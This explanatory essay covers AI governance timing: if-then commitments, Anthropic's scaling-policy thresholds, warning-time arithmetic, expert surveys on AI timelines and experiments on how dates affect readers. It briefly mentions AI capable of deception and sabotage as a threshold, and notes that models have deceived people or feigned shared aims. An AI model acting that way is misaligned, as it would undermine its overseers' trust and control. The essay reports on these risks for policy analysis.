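In AI, a plan of this kind is called an if-then commitment. Karnofsky (2024) describes the general form, in which a developer names a dangerous capability in advance, lists the safeguards such a model would need, and promises to delay the model if the safeguards aren't ready. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) points out that people can adopt such a rule without agreeing on whether the major risks are imminent. By then Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks of this kind, and sixteen companies had said they would write one.

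Someone who expects dangerous systems in 2028 and someone who expects them in 2060 can sign the same commitment to act when a warning sign appears, because the second doesn't expect to have to carry it out soon. This works less well for slow responses: if the safeguards take five years to build, the first person has to start at once, and the second has no reason to agree.

The thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, have no years attached. There are four:

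- AI that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known types of chemical or biological weapon.
- AI that could replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop new types.
- AI with enough access, independence and capacity for deception that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
- AI that could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams.

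Anthropic currently applies the last of these only to AI research. The threshold is met if models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met by a doubling of the rate of AI progress, plausibly because of automation. The company need only "observe or expect" this doubling, so it can act before measuring one. Doubling means fitting two years of normal progress into one, so if AI normally improves ninefold in a year by some measure, it would have to improve 81-fold.

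Anthropic has changed its response to crossing a threshold more than it has changed the thresholds themselves. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that in the first version of the policy, from 2023, the company promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Since February 2026 it has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it can't promise to follow those recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if one careful developer stops while the rest carry on, the least careful ones set the pace. It still promises to delay as needed if it has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In a close race, crossing a threshold leads to more safeguards and published analysis, but not necessarily to a pause.

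### How much warning is enough

Let *W* be the time between the signal and the event, *D* the time it takes to notice and confirm the signal, and *L* the lead time of the response. A trigger works only if

*W* > *D* + *L*

Suppose a regulator plans to build a secure facility for testing dangerous models as soon as a certain signal appears. The signal appears 18 months before the facility is needed, but the facility takes 36 months to build. Even if the regulator notices the signal the same day and starts building immediately, the facility opens 18 months too late. If confirming the signal takes three months, the facility opens 21 months too late.

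It could look for an earlier signal, but that would have to come more than 39 months before the event, and signals that early are more likely to be false alarms. It could also do some of the work in advance. If the first 24 months of building are already complete, the remaining 12 and the three for confirmation fit into the 18 months of warning, with three to spare. Otherwise it has to start building at least 21 months before the signal could be confirmed, based only on a forecast.

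Nobody knows exactly how long the warning, *W*, will be either. If being ready a year late is four times as bad for a planner as being ready a year early, then by the readiness formula the planner should accept at most a 20% chance that the warning is too short.

Faster progress also shortens the warning. An AI signal shows how far a system is from a dangerous ability, just as the council's gauge shows how far the water is from the top of the dyke. If automated research doubles the rate of progress, a gap that would have taken 18 months to close takes nine, and the regulator that had built two thirds of its facility in advance is six months late. Once AI crosses the threshold for automated research, every other signal leaves less time to prepare, which makes that threshold an awkward one to wait for.

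Anthropic has faced the lead-time problem. In May 2026 it doubted that it could move its work onto isolated networks, which are much harder to attack from outside, within one to two years. It also thought powerful AI might arrive in that time. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of its dated safety targets, records that it still went ahead with an inventory of what such networks would need and looked into the parts that would take longest to change. By October it had built prototypes and started using some of the controls. If it had waited for a model dangerous enough to require isolated networks, it would probably have started too late.

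### The signals so far

The clearest success is the set of protections that Anthropic calls ASL-3, which include automatic filters for questions about chemical and biological weapons. The company switched them on in May 2025, and Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to develop stronger safeguards. But Anthropic started work before the trigger. Its teams were already building the filters when it described them in October 2024, so it had at least seven months of lead time that it didn't have to find after the trigger.

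It has been harder to tell whether models have crossed the thresholds for later dangers. Anthropic admitted in February 2026 that these thresholds had turned out to be "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Better evidence requires a study of people working in a laboratory, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study is finished. *D* in the formula had therefore become longer than the time between models.

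The threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, known as CB-2, is one example. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed it, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, with some uncertainty, and again in November about Mythos 5.2.

The November evidence came partly from teams of people who used Mythos 5.2 on difficult scientific tasks. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. No report had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still tended to overestimate how new its ideas were. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the model had not crossed the threshold, but wanted to know what result would have counted as crossing it. Mowshowitz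 also expected that someone would one day find a way around the models' remaining weaknesses, and that their abilities would then jump suddenly. "I am not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance," Mowshowitz wrote.

The tests compare each model with the one before, which is a good way to track steady improvement but much less useful for predicting when the last obstacle will disappear. This is because a team held back by one missing skill can look far from success until the model supplies it. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* also noted that the judgement depends heavily on tests that need a lot of human work and are hard to repeat for every release.

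A LessWrong post, *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, proposes adding earlier thresholds for when AI removes particular bottlenecks in making a weapon. It notes that Anthropic had already added protections to Mythos 5 without deciding that the model had reached CB-2. Intermediate levels would lengthen *W* and make these early responses depend less on the company's judgement at the time. They would help little if a single jump in capability removed several bottlenecks at once.

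There was even less warning before the threshold for automated research was met. In July 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 had not crossed it and was not close to replacing the company's researchers. *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* (UA.News, 2026) reported that the company warned in its share prospectus in early November that it might soon reach the threshold. Later that month, the day after releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said the threshold had been met, based on the progress it expected from future models.

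Mowshowitz thought that Mythos 5.2 should already have counted. A few days earlier METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. The estimate was for a somewhat stronger internal model, but its range of 1.6 to 2.3 included a doubling. Anthropic also acknowledged in the prospectus that it had sometimes noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened.

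The word "expect" in the threshold allowed Anthropic to declare it met before observing the full acceleration, but the company's preparations were still incomplete. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, as it stood in October, gave early 2027 as the earliest plausible time for this kind of automation. The company planned to have central records of all its critical AI development by 1 January 2027 and a wide set of security improvements by 1 July. Its forecast was off by only a month or two, but that was enough for the threshold to be met before either deadline.

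### Why some people still prefer dates

People who prefer dates reply that a developer can find reasons to say a trigger hasn't been met. The developer usually sets the threshold, runs the test and interprets the result, and it loses money if the threshold has been crossed. Under Anthropic's current policy, much depends on whether the company can make a strong argument that a model is safe. Mowshowitz objected to this in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*: "They decide what is a good argument."

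Developers can also redefine a trigger as it comes closer. In April 2026 Anthropic specified that "doubling" meant doubling the rate of AI progress, not the productivity of researchers. The company called this a clarification, but it ruled out the reading that was easier to meet, since researchers who get twice as much done don't necessarily make progress twice as fast. In late May it revised its threshold for new biological weapons to match the threat more closely, and in June it judged that Mythos 5 fell below the revised threshold. Neither change proves bad faith, and bad definitions should be corrected, but outsiders can't easily tell a correction from an excuse. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee, points out that the company could always revise its commitments and had said so from the start.

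*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* presents a thought experiment in which someone in 2020 wrote a list of reasons to pause AI development. The list might have included AI that deceives people or pretends to share their aims. AI models have since done these things, or come close, and nobody has paused. The argument relies on hindsight, because no company signed that list and its items might have been poorly chosen. But it is a fair warning that a sign that would have alarmed people in advance can seem ordinary when it arrives gradually.

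Nobody needs a test to tell whether a fixed date has arrived, and no company or country can claim that it hasn't. This matters for any delay that rivals have to observe together, such as the one proposed in AI 2040.

Dates can move too. Anthropic postponed its inventory for isolated networks from 15 May to 30 September 2026 so that the same people could work on more urgent security improvements. But anyone could see that the first date had passed, so the company had to explain the delay, whereas a missed trigger may go unnoticed. The bigger weakness of dates is that they aren't tied to the danger. A restriction that expires in 2030 does so even if the systems are still unsafe, and one that begins in 2030 comes too late for a dangerous system built in 2028.

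### Dates for slow work, triggers for fast work

Planners can use both warning signs and dates, with the warning-time condition determining which to use for each response. In the earlier example, the signal gives 18 months' notice and takes three months to confirm, so a response that needs less than 15 months can wait for the signal, but a slower one needs a start date. The table uses the end of 2030 as the date to be ready, which the invented forecast implied for a regulator that weighs being late four times as heavily as being early.

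| Preparation | Lead time | When to start |
|---|---|---|
| Secure testing facility | 36 months | By the end of 2027 |
| Training inspectors | 24 months | By the end of 2028 |
| Checks on who may use a model | 6 months | At the trigger |
| Withdrawing a model from use | Days | At the trigger |

If the signal comes before the end of 2027, the regulator should start the slow work immediately as well. The work will be late, but less so than if the regulator waited for the scheduled date. The fast responses also need some preparation, since a regulator can withdraw a model within days only if it already has the legal power.

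Both halves of the plan need regular review, because forecasts change and projects overrun. At each review, the regulator revises the start dates, as in rolling-horizon planning, and checks whether the signal has appeared and whether 18 months is still a reasonable estimate of how much warning it gives. The reviews should have fixed dates, because a regulator that holds one only when something seems to have changed is relying on the same judgement that the review is meant to check.

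The interval between reviews is a compromise between catching signals early and testing carefully. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its evaluations from three months to six, to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. But a signal that appears just after one review can go unseen for almost six months. In the example, this would leave nine months for the response instead of 15, and a project that takes a year would have to move from the trigger list to the dated one. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, and an extra analysis within 30 days if it decides that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed.

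## Survey experiments: naming a year changes the forecast experts give

A regulator that counts back from a deadline to a start date needs a forecast, and many forecasts about advanced AI come from surveys of researchers. Survey writers can ask about dates in two ways. In a fixed-years question, they name a year, or a number of years from now, and ask how likely the event is by then. In a fixed-probabilities question, they name a probability, such as 50%, and ask for the year by which the event is that likely. Both kinds of answer are points on the same curve of probability over time, so someone with a settled forecast should give answers that match. But in the largest surveys of AI researchers, respondents on average forecast later dates when given years than when given probabilities.

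### The test in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI

The research group AI Impacts ran the Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its *FAQ* on the survey lists the 2024 results as coming soon, so the latest figures show what researchers believed in 2023, three years ago.

The 2022 survey had 738 respondents and the 2023 survey had 2,778, all of whom had recently published in leading AI venues. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report that they randomly split respondents into two equal groups and kept each person on the same question format throughout. One group estimated how many years it would take for each milestone to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other estimated the chance of reaching each milestone within 10, 20 and 50 years. For the most important question, the longest period was 40 years instead of 50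 because of a mistake in the first survey, which the team kept so that results would stay comparable between surveys. Respondents gave no probabilities for calendar years such as 2040, only for a number of years ahead.

Only 15% of the people invited in 2023 took part, and they may think differently from those who didn't. But participants were randomly assigned to a format, so the low response rate can't explain a difference between the two groups.

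The most important question was about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Counting from 2023, the median forecast for a 50% chance of it was 17 years (2040) in the fixed-probabilities group and 34 years (2057) in the fixed-years group.

Those figures come from curves fitted to the answers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) sets out the answers themselves, and the gap is just as clear there. The table gives the median response to each question.

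| Machines can do | Fixed-probabilities group: years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Fixed-years group: chance within a number of years |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 5, 20 and 50 years | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20, 50% in 40 |
| Every occupation | 40, 70 and 100 years | 0% in 10 years, 2% in 20, 10% in 50 |

For tasks, the fixed-years group expected both a 10% and a 50% chance to take twice as long to arrive as the other group did. For occupations, the two formats overlap only at 10%, which one group expected after 40 years and the other after 50.

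Forecasts for the job of shop assistant followed the same pattern. The median fixed-years respondent gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do the job within 20 years. About 85% of the fixed-probabilities group expected the chance to reach 50% within that time.

The effect appeared in all three published waves. AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* reports that in 2016 it also appeared among workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, so it isn't limited to AI researchers.

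A difference in question format can easily be mistaken for a change of opinion. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes a 2011 poll in which 35 people at a conference answered a fixed-probabilities question about human-level machine intelligence. Their median year for a 50% chance was 2050. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, the median for high-level machine intelligence was 2060. The later date doesn't necessarily mean that experts had become more cautious, because half of the 2022 respondents answered in the fixed-years format, which produces later dates, and the two polls questioned different kinds of people.

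Comparisons between AI Impacts' own waves are safer because the waves use the same mix of formats. The median for high-level machine intelligence fell from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. This 13-year fall is smaller than the 17-year gap between formats, but it seems to reflect a real change of view. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025 journal version) reports a significant shift among fixed-probabilities respondents alone. Even the 2023 fixed-years group expected the milestone sooner than the whole 2022 sample did, in 34 years rather than 37.

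### How two groups become one median

The 2047 forecast combines both groups' answers, and neither group gave 2047 as its median year. Grace and colleagues first fitted a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each respondent's three answers to get that person's probability for every future year, including years that nobody asked about. They then averaged all the respondents' probabilities year by year. If one person gives 90% by 2050 and another gives 10%, the average is 50% and 2050 becomes the median year, although neither of them would have chosen it.

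Grace and colleagues gave the two formats equal weight because they didn't know which was more accurate. The headline forecast would have been 2040 with only the fixed-probabilities answers and 2057 with only the fixed-years answers.

The choice of question format can matter a great deal to a planner. If being late is four times as bad for a regulator as being early, it should be ready by the time the probability of arrival reaches 20%. Linear interpolation between the median answers on tasks puts that point at about 2032 for the fixed-probabilities group and about 2038 for the fixed-years group. A regulator that needs six years to prepare should therefore start in 2026 based on the first group's answers, or in 2032 based on the second's.

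Averaging probabilities is also only one way to combine experts' forecasts. Averaging their years does not work, because Grace and colleagues recorded answers such as "never" as 100 million years, which puts the average time until a 10% chance of automating every occupation at about 508,000 years. Adamczewski prefers the median of the respondents' probabilities, though with very little confidence that it is better. The median gives lower probabilities than the average in the early years and higher ones later, so it makes experts as a group look more certain about when the milestone will come.

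The choice of curve matters much less. A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it often can't pass through all three of a person's answers. One respondent thought a milestone 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave a probability of 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma distributions with curves that pass through every answer and found that the combined forecast hardly changed.

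### Every task or every occupation

A different gap in the same survey is much larger. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. These are the median years:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

This gap comes from how the survey describes the event, not from naming years, because both questions were asked in both formats. An occupation seems to be a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. Yet in every wave, respondents expected machines to be able to do every occupation at least 69 years later than every task.

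Grace and colleagues don't know why, but the questions also differed in other ways. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the question about occupations, respondents had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a particular surgeon or electrician may make full automation seem harder.

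The 2116 figure is also less reliable than it looks. It is 93 years after the survey, but half of the respondents gave no probability for anything beyond 50 years, so their contribution depends on how their curves are extended. Adamczewski also found that many of the probabilities for 2080 and 2100 were close to 0% and many were close to 100%. An average of 50% around then mostly reflects disagreement between these two groups, since few respondents think the odds are even.

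Adamczewski argues that the two questions are about the same event and combines them. The table compares the result with that of the original method, which puts the median for occupations at 2110 in Adamczewski's recalculation.

| Answers combined | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, by averaging | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, by averaging | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
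| Both, by taking the median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Someone looking for the year when experts expect full automation could therefore take 2047, 2073 or 2116 from the same survey. People tend to quote the earliest. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 results and found seven that gave a date for tasks or occupations. Six of them gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both.

Combining the questions has a cost. If some respondents really did understand them differently, 2073 answers neither.

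### A survey in which the formats seem to agree

In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning that it perceives or feels things from its own point of view (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). Each person answered in one of the two formats. The fixed-years group gave probabilities for the present, 2034 and 2100. For the present, the median was 1% among researchers and 5% among the public.

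| Median answer | AI researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Chance by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Year of a 10% chance | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year of a 50% chance | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year of a 90% chance | 2100 | 2075 |

Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, found the year in which it reached 50%, and compared those years between the two formats. They found no significant difference (p = 0.882), which seems to contradict the AI Impacts surveys.

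The answers in the table agree less well. For 2100, the median researcher gave 70% in one format and, in effect, 90% in the other. The gap is wider for the public, whose median was 60% by 2100 in one format but 90% by 2075 in the other. The test may have missed this because it compared only the years in which people's curves reached 50%. For the typical fixed-years respondent, that year lies between 2034 and 2100. The survey included no question about the years in between, so the estimate depends heavily on the curve's assumed shape. A straight line between the researchers' two medians would reach 50% in about 2071, two decades later than the other group's answer of 2050.

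This survey suggests that the format effect can be small for dates in the next decade or so and still be large for distant ones, so it doesn't show that the effect has gone away.

### Why the formats might disagree

There are several possible causes, and they predict different things.

People may treat the years in a question as a hint about the right scale, which psychologists call anchoring. Someone who sees 10, 20 and 50 years may assume that 20 is a middling answer and give it a middling probability. If so, a list of 5, 10 and 20 years should produce earlier forecasts. The gap between the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities groups should also reverse for remote events, because a list that ends at 50 years would make them seem closer. The gap didn't reverse for occupations. The fixed-probabilities group put a 50% chance 70 years away, well past the end of the list, yet the fixed-years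 group still gave a later forecast.

Another possibility is that people avoid probabilities close to 0% and 100%, which would make fixed-years answers too high for near dates and too low for distant ones. Fixed-probabilities questions avoid this problem because they supply the 10% and the 90%. The survey on subjective experience fits this explanation quite well. A straight line between the researchers' fixed-probabilities medians gives 18% by 2034, below the 25% from the fixed-years group, but by 2100 the fixed-probabilities figure is the higher of the two.

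This explanation fits the AI Impacts question about tasks badly, because there the fixed-years group gave lower probabilities at every date. Many respondents also gave extreme answers. More than a quarter of the fixed-years group, for example, gave a 100% chance that machines would be able to do a shop assistant's job within 50 years.

Rounding seems too weak to double a forecast. People tend to answer in round numbers, such as 20 years or 50%, but this should move some answers earlier and others later. Rounding might matter when probabilities are tiny, because someone who thinks a milestone has a 1% chance within ten years may write 0%, which makes the fitted curve start rising later. If this contributes to the gap, letting people answer in odds, such as 1 in 500, should shrink it.

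In a 2023 study by Karger and others, which Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates put the risk of human extinction from AI nearly a million times lower when they saw examples of unlikely events and answered in odds. AI Impacts doubts that its own respondents are so easily swayed, because somebody rounding a minuscule chance would write 0% or 1%, whereas their median answer for extinction or something similarly bad was at least 5%.

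The fixed-probabilities format also assumes that the event will happen. Dreksler and colleagues didn't let people in that group answer "never", and they suspect that this made the forecasts earlier and less reliable. In a separate question, the median member of the public gave a 25% chance that AI will never have subjective experience. Anyone who believes that can't give a year by which the chance reaches 90%, because it never goes above 75%. The format requires one anyway, and the median answer was 2075. If this explains the gap, the gap should shrink when "never" is an option and be widest for events that many people consider impossible. It explains the distant dates better than the near ones.

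None of this shows which format produces more accurate forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that experts have no track record on AGI by which to judge them, though the forecast dates for some of the survey's narrower milestones have since passed. Experts may also have no stable forecast to measure. Adamczewski mentions the view that expert opinion on the date is undefined when answers depend this much on wording.

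### Three scenarios for the end of 2030

Survey writers can also set scenarios in a particular year and ask which is most likely. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey that began in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three waves, from a panel of 339 experts in industry, universities and policy.

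Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%, which leaves 49% for the moderate one.

In November 2025 a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that even the slow scenario included a lot of progress. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and it can make a three-minute song as good as a major label's. Household robots can load a dishwasher. Murphy and colleagues had summarised the scenario as progress levelling off near its current level. Panelists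 who expected less progress had no lower option to choose, and the critic thought that calling so much progress "slow" would make them raise their forecasts.

One of the report's authors, replying in a personal capacity, said that the question asked for the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower, and that they trusted the panel to understand this. Some respondents had said that AI had already reached the slow scenario. The author added that other questions covered a wider range of outcomes.

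The best-match rule lets pessimists choose the slow scenario even if they expect slower progress, but it can't rule out anchoring. That would require giving a random half of the panel a slower set of scenarios. The critic's software example also soon became outdated, because by late 2026 AI agents often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day. That part of the slow scenario no longer looks fast.

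The critic was also right about the arithmetic. The institute had asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, so that it could score the answers later, rather than how probable each scenario was. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. If it happens, the expert expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, 10%. The expected share is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%, or 26%. Another expert who thinks rapid progress is impossible, but expects 26% of the panel to choose "rapid" out of enthusiasm, would give the same answer.

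The report's author at first defended presenting the figures as probabilities and agreed only to add the words "best matching". By early December 2025 the institute had changed the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It corrected its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, in the same way. The figure is still hard to use, because respondents may have misread the question just as the report's authors did.

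### The panel's questions about 2040

Several of the panel's other questions use 2040 as a cut-off. In 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of experts gave more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven at the time.

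The panel has also answered the same question about 2040 twice, placing AI's impact by that year on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and level 9 a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the average forecast among experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 in mid-2025 to 8.06 in April and May 2026. The average rose more among superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments), from 7.50 to 7.89.

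In the same wave, the institute first asked panelists for the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It then asked when this would happen, assuming it did. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and that costs no more than five times as much as those professionals.

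The median expert gave an 80% chance of such a majority before 2100. If it happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Because these dates assume that it happens, summarizing them as "AGI by 2050" leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen before 2100. Multiplying these conditional chances by 80% gives an overall chance of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, reaching 50% in about 2057. These overall figures are approximate because they combine medians from separate questions. AGI might also exist for some time before most of the panel agrees that it does.

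Asking in two steps avoids the problem that "never" caused in the survey on subjective experience. The majority rule also avoids the confusion over the three scenarios, because "more than half of the panel agrees" is an event that can have a probability. The next two waves were mainly about the risks and benefits of AI.

### What a careful survey would do

Survey designers should use both formats, assign them at random, and publish the results separately as well as together. A reader who sees only the combined figure of 2047 can't know that one group's median was 2040 and the other's was 2057.

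Surveys also need to vary the years they list. If one random group gave probabilities for 5, 10 and 20 years and another for 20, 50 and 100, comparing their answers for 20 years would show how strong the anchoring is. Offering "never" to only half of the fixed-probabilities group would test the other main suspected cause. Asking about more dates would also help, because a curve drawn through only 2034 and 2100 is mostly guesswork between those years.

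AI Impacts' respondents never saw the curves that Grace and colleagues fitted to their answers. Researchers could show each respondent their curve during the survey and ask whether it looks right. A fixed-years respondent who sees that their answers imply a median of 2057 might want to change them or might be content, and either reaction would be useful to know.

The published result should be the whole distribution, or at least two points on it. Adamczewski suggests saying that experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 but will probably (80%) be feasible by 2103. Even these two points don't show how much the experts disagree. For 2048, the middle half of their estimates ranged from 1% to 60%.

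A survey that runs every year can ask about a fixed number of years ahead or a fixed date. AI Impacts asks about the next 20 years, which meant 2042 in one wave and 2043 in the next. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about 2040 both times, but the date was about a year closer the second time. Asking both kinds of question would let readers compare forecasts for the same year and see whether experts have changed their view of how far off the event is.

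## Experiments on readers: what a named year does to attitudes and choices

The years that forecasters give depend partly on the question's wording, and they reach people who had no part in the forecast, such as voters, ministers and funding officials. Someone who publishes a warning about 2030 usually hopes that the near date will prompt these people to prepare. The most direct test so far suggests that a nearer date makes little difference, at least to the general public.

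### The same warning with three different dates

Menon and Zhang (2025), in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that transformative AI would threaten people's jobs, and each was given a different arrival year (2026, 2030 or 2060). A control group read no date. The survey took place in March 2024, so the nearest date was less than three years away.

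The texts gave the year as a point prediction. They also described experts who thought that advances in machine learning and robotics could replace teachers, nurses, legal clerks, software engineers and many others, according to *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), an article from Menon's university, UC Merced. Participants then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's, and rated their confidence. They also rated how much they worried about losing work and whether they supported several policies, including retraining, limits on automation and a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone).

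Nearer dates generally didn't make people more concerned about losing jobs, and didn't increase support for any of those three policies. When Menon and Zhang combined the three dated groups, they found more concern about technological unemployment than in the control group, but no change in policy views. The year may not have caused the extra concern, because the texts also listed many threatened jobs, and that list alone could have worried people.

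UC Merced reports that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, but this doesn't fit the study's abstract or the rest of the university's own article, in which only the 2060 text significantly increased worry about job loss. That result isn't good evidence that the 2060 text worries people more than the 2026 text, because one group can differ significantly from the control group and another fall just short even when the two hardly differ from each other.

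The study could also easily have missed a small effect, such as a three-point rise in support for retraining. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people. For a yes-or-no question with opinion evenly split, the margin of error on the difference between two such groups is about 5.6 percentage points. However, a campaigner hoping for a large increase in public demand would need a rise of much more than three points.

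Menon and Zhang suggest that 2060 may have seemed more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. They didn't test how credible people found the forecasts, but the date in the text made no meaningful difference to when people expected job losses. Anyone who believed that AI would threaten most jobs in 2026 should have brought their estimate forward, so most readers of that forecast seem not to have believed it. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how little one paragraph changes people's expectations than of what they would do if they expected AI to take their jobs in two years.

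Readers may have been reasonable to ignore the paragraph. A single forecast from unnamed experts is weak evidence, and some policy views shouldn't depend on the date. Someone who opposes a basic income on principle will oppose it in 2026 and in 2060. But retraining has to begin before the jobs disappear, so a person who would start it 10 years ahead should care a great deal which of the two years is right.

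Each participant also saw only one year. Ebert and Prelec (2007), in *The Fragility of Time*, argue from four studies of choices about the near and far future that people pay too little attention to time, and that this attention is unusually easy to raise or lower. Their participants were more sensitive to time when each judged several delays. Seeing 2030 and 2060 side by side makes the 30-year gap obvious in a way that seeing "2030" alone does not. If this carries over to AI, a minister choosing between two forecasts would react to the dates more strongly than Menon and Zhang's participants did.

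### Warnings, experience and officials

Zhang had found something similar before the current AI boom. In three experiments in the Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019), making people more aware of automation at work didn't increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it. It also didn't make them less opposed to globalisation, as it might have if they had started to blame machines instead of foreign competition.

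People's views on social policy can shift, however. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) ran an online experiment with 1,041 working-age adults in Britain and let some of them use generative AI. Those who used it felt no more at risk than the others and liked the technology more, yet they became more supportive of progressive social policy. Haslberger and colleagues think concern for society outweighed self-interest. Using the technology seems to have changed policy views where warnings about it had not, though the two experiments took place in different countries and asked different questions.

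In an experiment on local officials in the United States, a prompt about AI's long-term effects did not significantly change what they expected those effects to be up to 2100. Officials might respond differently from the public because planning is part of their job, but this experiment gives no sign that they do. The year 2100 was only the cut-off in a question, and the prompt drew attention to the long term without changing a date from near to far. The experiment also measured what officials expected to happen, and an official could decide to start a programme earlier without changing that expectation, or change it without starting earlier.

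### The same moment as a date or as a delay

A text that gives the year 2026 makes a different claim from one that gives 2060, so a reader who treats them differently is responding to information. But at the end of 2026, "by the end of 2040" and "within fourteen years" mean the same thing, so a consistent planner would react the same way to both.

Most people discount later rewards, meaning that they value a sum of money less the longer they have to wait for it. *Four Score and Seven Years from Now* (Read, Frederick and colleagues, 2005) reports experiments in which people discounted less when the wait was given as a calendar date than when it was given as a length of time. Psychologists call this the date/delay effect.

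In their first experiment, 90 students at the London School of Economics chose between a smaller sum and a larger, later one. One question offered £370 or £450 nine months later. Some students saw the dates 26 September 2003 and 25 June 2004. Others saw "4 months" and "13 months", and the rest saw the same delays in weeks.

Each choice indicates whether a student's discount rate is above or below about 30% a year. At that rate, £370 grows to about £450 in nine months, so a student should wait for the £450 only if their own rate is lower. The other three questions had different sums and delays but almost exactly the same break-even rate. Students chose to wait 59% of the time when the questions gave dates, 27% when they gave delays in months, and 19% when they gave delays in weeks. Most choices therefore implied a discount rate below 30% with dates and above 30% with delays.

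The table shows how often people preferred the larger, later sum in this experiment and the next three.

| What participants did | Dates | Delays | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose between imaginary sums | 59% | 27% (months), 19% (weeks) | |
| Filled in a missing sum or time to make two offers equal | 48% | 24% | |
| Chose between sums that two participants would really receive | 65% | 22% | |
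| Chose between imaginary sums up to five years away | 40% | 19% | 21% |

The last row shows that students who saw both a date and a delay chose almost exactly like those who saw only the delay. A report that adds "fourteen years from now" after "2040" may therefore cancel any extra patience the date alone would have produced in readers. But planners need the number of years so they can subtract a lead time from it, and patience doesn't help them if they should already have started.

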